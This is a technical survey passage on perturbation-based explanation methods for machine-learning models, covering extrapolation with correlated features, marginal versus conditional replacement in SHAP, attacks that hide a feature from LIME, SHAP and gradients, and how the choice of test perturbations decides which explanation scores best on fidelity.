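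Bansal and colleagues also say that researchers often set these values at random or tune them by trial and error. The random seed is the clearest case of an unmotivated choice, since no seed can be better than another, and it makes sense to average over many. For other settings, evidence has ruled out some values without identifying a right one. The tennis ball example shows that a patch can be too small, and the Eskimo dog example shows that average colours can fail to hide an object. Tan and colleagues report that with the default kernel width, LIME's surrogate explains almost none of the variation in the network's output.

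The function x₁ × x₂ illustrates the last sense, in which the model and the data do not determine the choice. Knowing the function completely does not help us choose between replacing an input with 0 and replacing it with 1. Sturmfels and colleagues support this reading for baselines, since every baseline they tried rests on its own assumption about what missing information looks like. Zhang and colleagues support it for the sampling range, because the forest uses both sets of features.

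There can be a good reason to choose one perturbation over another even when the data don't determine the choice. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, sampling narrowly makes sense for finding out which small changes would alter one prediction, and sampling widely makes sense for finding out what separates this group of cases from the others.

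## What goes wrong when perturbed inputs look like no real input?

Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can describe a person who could not exist. Suppose a model predicts pay from age and years of work experience, and its training data contain four people who started work at 21 and never stopped. An analyst shuffles the experience column to measure how much the model relies on it.

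| Person | Age | Real experience | Shuffled experience | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 1 | 27 | No |
| B | 35 | 14 | 40 | No |
| C | 48 | 27 | 1 | Yes, but unlike anyone in the data |
| D | 61 | 40 | 14 | Yes, but unlike anyone in the data |

The training data contain no one like this, so the model's predictions for all four shuffled rows are extrapolations that the data do not determine. For example, the formulas 30 + experience and 9 + age (in thousands of dollars) give the same pay for all four real people, but for the shuffled version of A, the first gives 57 and the second gives 31. Shuffling experience has a large effect on the first model and none on the second, although no test on the real data could distinguish them.

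### Shuffling correlated features

Hooker and Mentch (2019) argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the permutation test, which scores features by shuffling their values, can be highly misleading when features depend on one another. For instance, if a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes the analyst query the model about pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

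They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true relationship. Each of ten features was uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0 × x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise.

Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression on 2,000 observations, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over 50 simulations. When all the features were independent, the three models ranked them in the order of their coefficients. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked those two above x₃, x₄ and x₅, even though all five have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear regression also had to extrapolate, but it did so correctly and kept the right order because the true relationship was linear.

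A simpler simulation shows why the forest makes this mistake. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is strongly correlated with x₁. Each tree divides the input space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training points in each one. Those points lie along a diagonal, so the corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low is almost empty. A rectangle that extends into that corner gets its average from points where both features are high or from points where both are low. Lowering x₂ alone can therefore lower the prediction, so x₂ appears to matter. The problem with neural networks is different, because networks trained on different samples make widely varying predictions away from the data.

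More data only partly solves this problem. Hooker and Mentch reduced the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and tried samples of 100 to 5,000 observations. In large samples, the distortion disappeared when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong.

Extrapolation can also produce absurd results on real data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to a standard dataset of 506 Boston housing records. The model explained about 92 per cent of the variance in the test data. For a house worth 8.8 thousand dollars, for which the model predicted 6.0, SHAP gave the property-tax rate an attribution of 448. The model predicted prices of around −1,000 for some of the artificial inputs used to compute that attribution. A random forest trained on the same data was much less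 affected, which makes sense because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

### Hiding a feature from LIME and SHAP

The independent noise that LIME adds to tabular data breaks the correlations between features. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) plotted LIME's synthetic points alongside real records and found the two easy to tell apart. Hooker and Mentch are therefore too generous to LIME when they write that LIME and saliency maps avoid extrapolation because both examine the model near real data.

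They then built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender on inputs that looked real, but used a harmless feature on inputs that looked synthetic. LIME and KernelSHAP base their explanations largely on synthetic inputs, so those explanations mostly described the harmless behaviour. The table gives the share of test cases in which the explanation ranked another feature above race or gender.

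| Dataset | Hidden feature | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 criminal defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | White share of population | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% |

The classifiers built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the openly biased ones on every real test case. But those built to fool SHAP agreed with the biased ones on 91 per cent of real test cases for COMPAS, 80 per cent for German Credit and 75 per cent for Communities and Crime.

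SHAP was also harder to fool when the harmless behaviour depended on two features. The attack then kept the hidden feature out of first place in only 67 per cent of COMPAS cases and 71 per cent of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to completeness, which tends to spread the attributions over several features. Changing LIME's kernel width didn't help to expose the hidden feature, which is unsurprising because reweighting the synthetic points doesn't make them more realistic.

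Slack and colleagues designed these classifiers to make LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations, so the results are little evidence of how often this happens with ordinary models. But they do show that a classifier can use race even when an explanation from either method doesn't show it.

### Gradients have the same weakness

Gradients can have the same problem, even though the analyst computes them at a real input, because even a tiny change to one feature alone can lead away from the data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows how a model's owner could exploit this.

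In their example, a bank scores loan applicants with the formula 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which are always 40 per cent of income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes gender look unimportant. An auditor could still notice something odd in this toy case, because with gradient times input, the attributions of income and taxes almost cancel, leaving the original 0.1 × income.

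Anders and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that the data occupy a thin surface within the input space, called the data manifold. If the data vary in only d independent directions and the input has D features, then for any classifier there is another that agrees with it everywhere on the manifold but has a gradient close to any target the model's owner chooses. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D. For example, if images with 784 pixels varied in only 20 independent ways, the bound would be about 0.026. Training fixes only the slopes along the manifold, and many more directions point away from it.

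They also demonstrated this on three image datasets by retraining networks so that their saliency maps showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single retrained network produced manipulated maps for the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

### Making perturbed inputs more realistic

To fix this, Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that points along the data manifold. For the bank, this gives weights of about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes, whether or not the bank has tampered with the formula. Gender is again clearly the most important feature, but taxes get some credit even though the original formula didn't use them.

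The direction of the manifold is obvious in this example, but for images the analyst has to estimate it. For one of the three datasets, this took 48 hours on four graphics processors.

The corresponding remedy for perturbation methods is to switch from marginal replacement, which KernelSHAP usually uses, to conditional replacement, where the new values must fit the features still present. In the pay example, marginal replacement could give the 22-year-old 40 years of experience, while conditional replacement would give one year.

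Conditional replacement requires a model of how the features depend on one another. In 2019, Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed estimating this dependence from real records, giving more weight to those that closely match the input on the features being kept. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, write that such methods do not scale to complex data and offer two alternatives. One trains a generative model to fill in the missing features. The other trains a network to predict the explained model's output directly from an incomplete input, so it needs no artificial inputs.

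On a small dataset about drug use, Frye and colleagues could compute the conditional averages directly and check the estimates against them. The lowest achievable squared error was 0.0436. The direct method reached 0.0441, compared with 0.0536 for the generative model and 0.0634 for marginal replacement. This confirms that the direct method estimates conditional averages well, but it doesn't show that they make better explanations, because the score is defined so that conditional averages do best.

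For images, the equivalent is generative infilling. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) introduced FIDO-CA, which looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to preserve the network's score. It assigns each pixel a probability of being kept, draws random masks from these probabilities, fills in the gaps with a generative network, then adjusts the probabilities and repeats. This takes about a minute per image. Unlike Prediction Difference Analysis, FIDO-CA can remove separate regions at the same time.

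On 1,971 images, a smaller share of the highlighted area fell outside the labelled object's bounding box with FIDO-CA than with blurring, average colours or random colours. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, because the box marks where the object is, which may not be what the network used. FIDO-CA also did well in a deletion test, but the test filled gaps with the same generative network that FIDO-CA uses, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge may have favoured it.

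The quality of infilled images depends on the generator. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) combined LIME with infilling and found it more robust than ordinary LIME on scenes, close-ups and tiny objects, which are roughly the images the generator could fill convincingly. But if a good generator redraws a dog's missing ear, the network's score may hardly change, and the ear will look unimportant even if the network used it.

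In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) tested realistic sampling against the kind of classifier that Slack and colleagues had built. They trained a generative network to produce LIME's samples and discarded the least convincing ones. Ordinary LIME never ranked the hidden feature first on any of the three datasets. The new version did so in 99.9 per cent of cases for COMPAS, 61 per cent for German Credit and 7 per cent for Communities and Crime. These figures fell to 84, 29 and 6 per cent when the adversary had access to the new sampler.

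The last dataset has 100 features, so ranking the hidden feature first is difficult. Even against the informed adversary, the new version put it in the top ten in more than 80 per cent of cases. Realistic sampling therefore makes a feature harder to hide, but how much harder depends on the data. Researchers are still working on defences. *SHLIME* (2025), for example, revisits the classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP on COMPAS.

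### True to the model or true to the data?

Some researchers think conditional replacement is a mistake even when it works perfectly. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the example of a model that uses only one of two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

The two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the average output when the analyst keeps only some of the features is as follows.

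| Features kept | Conditional replacement | Marginal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two schemes differ only when x₂ is the one feature the analyst keeps. Conditional replacement sets x₁ to 1, because x₁ must be 1 when x₂ = 1, so the average output is 1. Marginal replacement draws x₁ independently of x₂, so the average is ½.

With conditional replacement, x₂ adds ½ when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is ¼, the same as for x₁. With marginal replacement, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets ½. Conditional replacement therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the model ignores.

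Janzing and colleagues defend marginal replacement by distinguishing between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that somebody has 40 years of experience, we can infer that they are probably over 55, but typing 40 into a program's experience field does not change its age field. They argue that an explanation of a program should describe the effect of its inputs, and so should treat features as values that somebody sets. This approach requires no assumptions about cause and effect in the outside world.

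Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones because these were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should have been defined with marginal averages in the first place. In their view, researchers who try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional averages more accurately are making it worse.

Their experiments add little to this argument. For linear models, they define the true attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from its mean, and find that marginal replacement comes closer to it. But marginal replacement calculates exactly this quantity, so their definition guaranteed the result.

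Frye and colleagues defend conditional replacement with three experiments. In the first, they trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then adjusted the network so that changing the entry for sex had almost no effect on its output. The adjusted network agreed with the original on 98.5 per cent of the data and was equally accurate. The overall importance of sex fell to zero with marginal replacement but stayed about the same with conditional replacement.

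Frye and colleagues say that marginal replacement hides the model's dependence on sex. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the adjusted network ignores the sex entry and gets the same information from other features. Both descriptions are accurate. Conditional replacement detects that sex carries information about the prediction, but it would also detect this in a model that used only job titles, if men and women tended to hold different jobs.

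The second experiment, on an outlier detector, makes a stronger case against marginal replacement. Each record had 20 features, which normally all clustered around 0 or all around 1. In outliers, the first five features had switched to the opposite value. The detector was 100 per cent accurate, so a good explanation should rank those five features highest. With marginal replacement, between a quarter and two thirds of explanations did not, depending on the noise in the data. Conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement combines values from different records, which often creates new outliers that the detector flags while the explanation is being computed.

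In the third experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. The results matched the conditional attributions of the original forest. With a good enough model, conditional replacement therefore describes how informative each feature is about the outcome. This is what "true to the data" means, whereas marginal replacement is called "true to the model".

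### What each scheme can answer

The two pay formulas show what each scheme measures. Person D, with 40 years of experience, has a predicted pay of 70, 19.5 above the average of 50.5. The table shows how Shapley values divide this difference.

| Replacement | Model: 30 + experience | Model: 9 + age |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Age 0, experience 19.5 | Age 19.5, experience 0 |
| Conditional | 9.75 each | 9.75 each |
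| Causal, if age determines experience | 9.75 each | Age 19.5, experience 0 |

The last row uses a third approach, from *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). It also treats features as values that somebody sets, but it accounts for what else would change in the real world as a result. If growing older brings more experience, age gets credit in the first model for its indirect effect through experience. Experience gets no credit in the second model, because gaining experience does not make anyone older. This approach requires the analyst to know or assume which features cause which. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the Shapley value so that one explanation can cover both the model and the dependencies between its features.

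Marginal replacement can identify which inputs a model uses, at least for simple formulas like these. But for a complicated model, the result may mostly reflect how the model behaves on impossible inputs, and the model's owner can manipulate that behaviour. Conditional replacement measures how informative each feature is about the predictions for realistic inputs. It is harder to manipulate, but it can't distinguish two models that agree on the data.

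This matters when the data change. If the company starts hiring people who began work at 30, a 50-year-old with 20 years of experience would get 50 from the first model and 59 from the second. You couldn't predict this difference from the conditional attributions computed on the old data.

The disagreement even affects which importances count as correct in a simulation. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation in 2026, they used conditional replacement to calculate the true importances. With a correlation of 0.9, the true importance of x₁ fell from 0.167 to 0.033, below the 0.044 for x₇, whose coefficient is half as large. Hooker and Mentch had ranked the features by their coefficients, which puts x₁ level with x₃ and well above x₇. Random forests overrate x₁ by either standard, so the warning about permutation still holds.

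Borgonovo and colleagues also show that conditional replacement can be hard to carry out. They transform each feature to a normal distribution before generating realistic replacements, and they prove that this works if the dependence between the features is a Gaussian copula. Their simulated data met this condition, and the estimates for the linear model and the neural network nearly matched the true values.

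Real data may not have that form. In the Boston regression, ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220. Two versions of the new method, which differ in how they generate the replacements, reduced it to 54 and 0.72. Both versions are meant to estimate the same conditional quantity, but its true value is unknown for real data, so we can't tell which estimate is closer.

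## What does fidelity on synthetic neighbours measure?

Synthetic neighbours are altered copies of the input being explained. To compute a local fidelity score, the analyst generates a set of them, runs both the model and the surrogate on each one, and summarises how much their outputs differ.

For numerical outputs, the summary is usually the mean squared error or R², where

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the model's outputs).

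An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the model on every neighbour. A surrogate that always predicts the model's average output scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For classifiers, analysts often report the share of neighbours that the surrogate and the model put in the same class.

### One prediction, two winning slopes

Suppose two explanations of min(x, 1) at x = 2 give x different slopes. One uses the gradient, which is 0. The other uses 0.5, which is the Integrated Gradients attribution (1) divided by the distance from the baseline (2). Each explanation predicts that moving x will change the output by its slope times the step.

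| Test | Mean squared error of slope 0 | Mean squared error of slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps drawn uniformly, up to 0.5 in either direction | 0 | 0.021 |
| Replace x with 0 | 1 | 0 |

The small steps keep x between 1.5 and 2.5, where the output is always 1, so slope 0 is exactly right and slope 0.5 predicts changes that do not happen. Replacing x with 0 lowers the output by 1. Slope 0.5 predicts this drop (0.5 × 2 = 1), while slope 0 predicts no change.

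Slope 0 still scores better with larger uniform steps, up to about 2.9 in either direction. An analyst who prefers one of the explanations can therefore find a test on which it scores better, without making any arithmetic error.

### Infidelity and its minimiser

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned this kind of test into a general measure called infidelity. Let I be a random perturbation, with one entry per feature, that the analyst subtracts from the input. The output then falls by

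Δ = f(x) − f(x − I).

An explanation φ predicts a fall of φ·I, which is the sum of each feature's score times its perturbation. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the prediction and the actual fall:

infidelity(φ) = E[ (φ·I − Δ)² ].

Lower is better. With one feature, the best φ is easy to find. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero gives E[I(φI − Δ)] = 0, and so

φ* = E[IΔ] / E[I²].

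This is the slope of a least-squares regression of output changes on perturbations, with no intercept. With several features, the solution is

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[IΔ],

where IIᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in I. The inverse exists only if the perturbations vary in enough directions.

Yeh and colleagues write the same solution as a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. They note that one could replace Integrated Gradients with any other method whose attributions add up to the change in the output.

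The algebra also shows what happens to every other explanation. With one feature,

infidelity(φ) = infidelity(φ*) + (φ − φ*)² × E[I²].

The first term is the same for every explanation being compared, so ranking explanations by infidelity means ranking them by their distance from φ*. φ* depends only on the model, the input and the distribution of I, so for a given model and input, the analyst's choice of test distribution determines which attribution scores best. In the two-slope example, φ* is 0 for the small steps and 0.5 for the replacement.

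Yeh and colleagues work out which familiar methods have the best fidelity under which perturbations. The table adds Gaussian noise, a case that follows from the calculation that linked C-LIME to SmoothGrad. It also gives the attribution scores with the best fidelity for min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1).

| Perturbation in the test | Winner | Winning scores |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny step in one feature at a time | Plain gradient | 0 and 0 |
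| Set one feature at a time to zero | Occlusion | 0 and 0 |
| Set all features to zero together | Any attribution that satisfies completeness | Any two numbers that add up to 1 |
| Set random groups to zero, with the Shapley weights | Shapley value | ½ and ½ |
| Gaussian noise on all features, σ = 1 | SmoothGrad with σ = 1 | 0.24 and 0.24 |

When feature values differ from 1, the analyst has to divide occlusion and Shapley attributions by those values before computing infidelity, because infidelity multiplies attributions by perturbations. Skipping this step can ruin a comparison. For the lender's formula, the undivided attributions of +100 and −40 would imply that an extra thousand dollars of income raises the score by 100, when it actually raises it by 2. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing slopes with slopes and contributions with contributions.

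An infidelity of zero can also mean very little. When the test sets one feature at a time to zero, there are d changes to predict and d scores to choose, so occlusion gets a perfect result for any model. Han and colleagues use sine functions to show how much such a test can miss. For instance, sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 2 and x = 0, so a slope of 0 correctly predicts the change when x is set to zero. But the function goes through a full cycle between them, and its gradient at x = 2 is π.

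Finding the explanation that minimises a measure is a good way to see what the measure favours. Yeh and colleagues also measure how much an explanation changes when the input moves slightly. A constant explanation that ignores the input minimises this measure, so nobody should use the measure alone. The explanations that minimise infidelity are more sensible, but they differ from test to test.

Yeh and colleagues also used infidelity to design new explanations, including one for images that removes random square patches. They report that these explanations beat existing methods on quantitative measures and in experiments with people. An explanation built to minimise infidelity should have low infidelity, so the human experiments are more independent evidence.

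### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues make a more general claim in their no free lunch theorem. It starts from the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model in a class G can achieve over the whole input domain:

d(f, G) = min over g in G of ( max over x of loss(f, g, x) ).

If f belongs to G, d(f, G) is zero. According to the theorem, any explanation g* whose loss is at most ε throughout one neighbourhood has a maximum loss of at least d(f, G) in some other neighbourhood.

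To prove this, we draw the new neighbours uniformly from the straight line between the input being explained and the input where g* does worst. The maximum loss on this line is then the worst loss of g* anywhere, which can't be smaller than d(f, G), the lowest worst-case loss available to any model in the class.

For min(x, 1) on the domain from 0 to 4, the straight line with the smallest worst-case error is 0.375 + x/4. Its error is 0.375 at x = 0, 1 and 4, so d is about 0.14 in squared error. The horizontal line g = 1 fits perfectly between 1.5 and 2.5, but its squared error at x = 0 is 1. The theorem's bad neighbourhood is the segment from x = 2 to x = 0.

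The theorem is limited because the worst input can be far from the one being explained and may not resemble real data. If the lender only needs an explanation for inputs between 1.5 and 2.5, the domain shrinks to that interval, d becomes 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also concerns the maximum loss, while most fidelity scores are averages. On the line from 2 to 0, for example, the average squared error of g = 1 is only about 0.17.

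The proof never uses ε either. It applies equally to an explanation that fits badly everywhere, so it does not show that fitting one neighbourhood well worsens the fit in another. It shows that every explanation fits badly somewhere if f is not in G, but not that another explanation would fit better there. The minimiser of infidelity supports the critique better, because it is a different explanation for each test.

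### The experiment behind the theorem

Han and colleagues also compared methods under two kinds of perturbation. They explained 100 predictions and, for each, took the k features with the lowest scores. They either replaced these features with zero or added Gaussian noise to them, and recorded the absolute change in the prediction. If the scores are right, perturbing these features should make little difference, so a smaller change is better.

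For a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zero. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best when the test added noise to them. The pattern held for the other models, for the second dataset, and when the test changed the top-ranked features instead. Han and colleagues conclude that the type of perturbation in an evaluation "directly determines explanation method performance".

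The result is strong evidence that the test can determine the winner, but explaining it does not require the no free lunch theorem. The same reversal happens for the lender's formula, which is linear, so d is 0 and the theorem does not apply. For the applicant at (50, 10), setting income to zero changes the score by 100 and setting debt to zero changes it by 40, so income matters more. But debt matters more under noise with a standard deviation of one thousand dollars, which changes the score by an average of 3.2 through debt and 1.6 through income.

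The two methods that did best with noise return slopes, while the other five return contributions. As the networks may have been nearly linear, the results probably reflect this difference more than the curvature of the models. Curvature makes the winner under infidelity depend on the perturbation scheme, at least once the scores have the right units, because the slopes of a linear model have zero infidelity under every scheme.

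### Testing surrogates on each other's neighbours

Scoring each surrogate on the other's neighbours is a direct way to separate the quality of a surrogate from the choice of test. Lahiri and Edakunni (2020) did this for LIME and their own method in *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees*. Their surrogate is a linear model tree, a decision tree with a separate linear formula in each leaf. They fit it to points from a generative network trained on the 20 real records closest to the input. LIME fits a single weighted linear regression to random points generated without accounting for the dependence between features.

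They used seven public datasets and a random forest as the model to explain. For each of 25 test cases, both methods generated 500 neighbours. In the first three rows below, the score is the typical error divided by the standard deviation of the forest's outputs, so lower is better. In the other four, it is the share of neighbours on which the surrogate and the forest agree, so higher is better.

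| Dataset | Generated neighbours: tree | Generated neighbours: LIME | LIME's neighbours: tree | LIME's neighbours: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest fires (error) | 0.55 | 1.17 | 14.29 | 0.83 |
| Abalone (error) | 0.42 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.46 |
| Car fuel use (error) | 0.24 | 0.89 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Heart disease (agreement) | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Breast cancer (agreement) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
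| Banknotes (agreement) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Diabetes (agreement) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

Each method scores best on its own neighbours in all seven datasets. Some of the differences are very large. In one case, the tree predicted the forest on LIME's neighbours with an error of 14.29 standard deviations. That is an R² of about −203, far worse than predicting a constant. A method's scores on its own neighbours are somewhat too favourable, because its surrogate was fitted to those same points.

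The reversal comes from the data the surrogates were trained on, not from the difference between a tree and a linear model. In another comparison, Lahiri and Edakunni trained and scored the tree on LIME's neighbours. Its error on the forest fires dataset was then 0.56 instead of 14.29, and it beat LIME on all seven datasets.

Lahiri and Edakunni read the cross-test as support for their sampler. They point out that LIME does better on the generated neighbours than the tree does on LIME's, and conclude that the generated points represent the locality with less noise. LIME does better on five of the seven datasets, but the tree is very slightly ahead on abalone and heart disease. Another explanation is that LIME's neighbours cover a wider area. A surrogate fitted to a wide area has usually been fitted to some points in the narrow area inside it, while one fitted to the narrow area has to extrapolate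 everywhere else. The difference could therefore be due to the size of the two neighbourhoods instead of their quality.

There may still be good reasons to prefer the generated points, such as realism, but one could make that case without looking at any fidelity score.

Lahiri and Edakunni also ran a test that doesn't use synthetic neighbours for scoring. They explained shallow decision trees, where the path through the tree shows which features determine a prediction, and counted how many of those features each method ranked in its top half. LIME found 72 per cent of them for breast cancer, 81 per cent for heart disease and 98 per cent for diabetes. The new method found 75, 82 and 82 per cent.

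So the new method's large advantage on its own neighbours almost disappeared for two datasets and reversed for the third. The comparison is imperfect because it used shallow trees instead of random forests and covered only three datasets, but it suggests that a much higher fidelity score need not mean a much better account of which features the model uses.

### Fidelity close to the input

Some tests use neighbours that none of the competing methods generated. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) define local fidelity as a surrogate's accuracy inside a ball around the input. They choose the ball's radius after fitting the surrogate and draw test points uniformly from the ball. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that the surrogate scores a random point from one class above a random point from the other. An AUC of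 0.5 is no better than chance.

They first tried LIME on a dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents. At three different inputs, LIME's boundaries had similar slopes, although the random forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each one. LIME's local fidelity was clearly lower in small balls around the input than in large ones, so the surrogate fitted worst in the area it was supposed to describe.

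The cause was LIME's sampling. This version of LIME drew points from the whole dataset and gave nearby ones more weight, so features that matter across the dataset could hide those that matter locally. Laugel and colleagues instead sample around the nearest point that the model puts in the other class. On four public datasets, they tested the surrogates in balls with a radius of 5 per cent of the largest distance from the input to any record. LIME's average scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.86, and the new method's from 0.79 to 0.98. Tuning LIME's kernel width for each dataset helped only slightly, and made one score worse.

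This is better evidence than a score on a method's own neighbours, because the new method trained on balls centred on the decision boundary, while the test used balls centred on the input. But the test isn't wholly neutral, because AUC requires points from both classes and so mostly measures how well a surrogate locates the boundary, which the new method was designed to do. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that the radius can be too small to reach the boundary.

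Even so, their result is a fair criticism of LIME. Users take a local surrogate to describe the model near one input, and a test near that input shows that LIME with its default settings can fail to do so. LIME may still describe the model correctly over a larger region, as in the earlier test of its sampling range, but users would then need to know how large that region is.

### How researchers score new methods

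Scoring each method on its own neighbours is still accepted practice. The method in *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) resembles that of Laugel and colleagues. It adds small amounts of noise to copies of the input, moves each copy just across the model's decision boundary and then just back again, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting pairs of points.

Khadka and colleagues tested four versions of ABLE on six datasets with three neural networks each. In 16 of the 18 combinations, at least one version had a higher R² than LIME and three methods derived from it. The best version averaged 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME. But the methods were scored on different test points. ABLE's came from a small ball around the input, while each of the other methods was tested on points from its own sampling procedure.

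Even a fixed surrogate can get very different scores depending on the range of inputs it is tested on. The line 2x − 1 touches the curve x² at x = 1. Its R² is 0.99 on inputs within 0.2 of that point and 0.53 on inputs within 2. This gap is about as large as the one between ABLE and LIME, although the line and the curve are the same in both tests.

Khadka and colleagues also chose the radius of 0.2 because ABLE's fidelity was highest there, although average fidelity only fell from 0.908 to 0.890 when they increased the radius to 1. A radius of 1 is still small by LIME's standards, so the size of the ball may matter more than this drop suggests. If LIME gives each standardised feature a standard deviation of 1, its neighbours for a dataset with 54 features typically lie about 7 units from the centre. ABLE may well be the better method near the input, but finding out would require scoring all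 the methods on the same points.

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, measure how far a single feature must move to flip the model's classification, and compare this with the surrogate's estimate. They also use this test to shape the explanation. For one person whom a network gave a 72 per cent probability of diabetes, the glucose value had to fall from 0.24 to −1.08 on a standardised scale. The surrogate estimated −0.72, an error of 0.36.

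This measure is relevant to a question that a patient might ask. However, CLEAR can also add the same flipping points to the data it uses to fit the surrogate. Its fidelity was on average more than 40 per cent higher than LIME's in five case studies, but some of that advantage could come from fitting the surrogate to the points used to test it.

*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) matches the test to the question more carefully. It calls the choice of perturbation distribution crucial, and uses infidelity with Gaussian noise specifically to evaluate explanations of local behaviour. It separates these from explanations relative to a baseline, and notes that a ranked test based on baseline replacement favours the baseline explanations. The definition of the infidelity test still determines which explanation scores best. If the noise had σ = 0.2 on every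 feature, that would be SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2. Because the paper adds noise to only some of the features at a time, it is instead a close variant of SmoothGrad. This is a reasonable standard for judging how well an explanation describes small changes, but it would be a poor one for judging contributions.

Infidelity scores are also noisy. Iselborn and colleagues estimated them for skin-lesion images using between 20 and 640 random perturbations, and the uncertainty ranges for different methods overlapped strongly. Many scores were so close that telling the methods apart required many model runs.

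### When a fidelity score is informative

Fidelity depends on the model as well as the perturbation scheme, because every score is computed from the model's actual outputs. If the model were min(x, 3) instead of min(x, 1), slope 1 would beat slopes 0 and 0.5 on both of the earlier tests at x = 2. A fidelity score measures how well an explanation predicts a particular model on particular inputs. It becomes misleading when someone reports it without saying which inputs were used.

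Some explanations also score worse than others under every distribution of steps. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, no step changes the output by more than its own size or in the opposite direction, so the best slope always lies between 0 and 1. Infidelity rises as the slope moves away from the best one in either direction, so a slope of −1 always has higher infidelity than a slope of 0, and a slope of 2 always has higher infidelity than a slope of 1. An analyst who scores explanations under several reasonable schemes can safely reject any that scores worse than another under all of them, even if the order of the rest is unclear.

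The most basic check of a surrogate is whether it reproduces the prediction it explains. It should do so under any perturbation scheme, and checking this requires no neighbours. White and d'Avila Garcez applied LIME to a random forest that classifies iris flowers, following an example from LIME's online tutorial. In about 20 per cent of the explanations, the surrogate's output differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4.

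Comparing the remaining explanations is informative when the question determines the perturbation scheme. Suppose the lender wants to tell applicants how a pay rise of up to five thousand dollars would change their scores. The test should then sample pay rises in that range. An explanation that wins this test is better for this purpose, even if another would win with every income set to zero. The explanation that wins by construction isn't a problem here, because it is the best linear answer to the lender's question.

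But the lender has to choose the scheme before seeing the scores, and for reasons that do not depend on which method it favours. Otherwise, a researcher can try several schemes and keep the one that favours a new method, and a company can do the same to get the explanation it wants. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a bank that must explain why it refused a loan and has an incentive to hide discrimination. LIME has many adjustable settings, so the bank could pick those that make a discriminatory decision look harmless.

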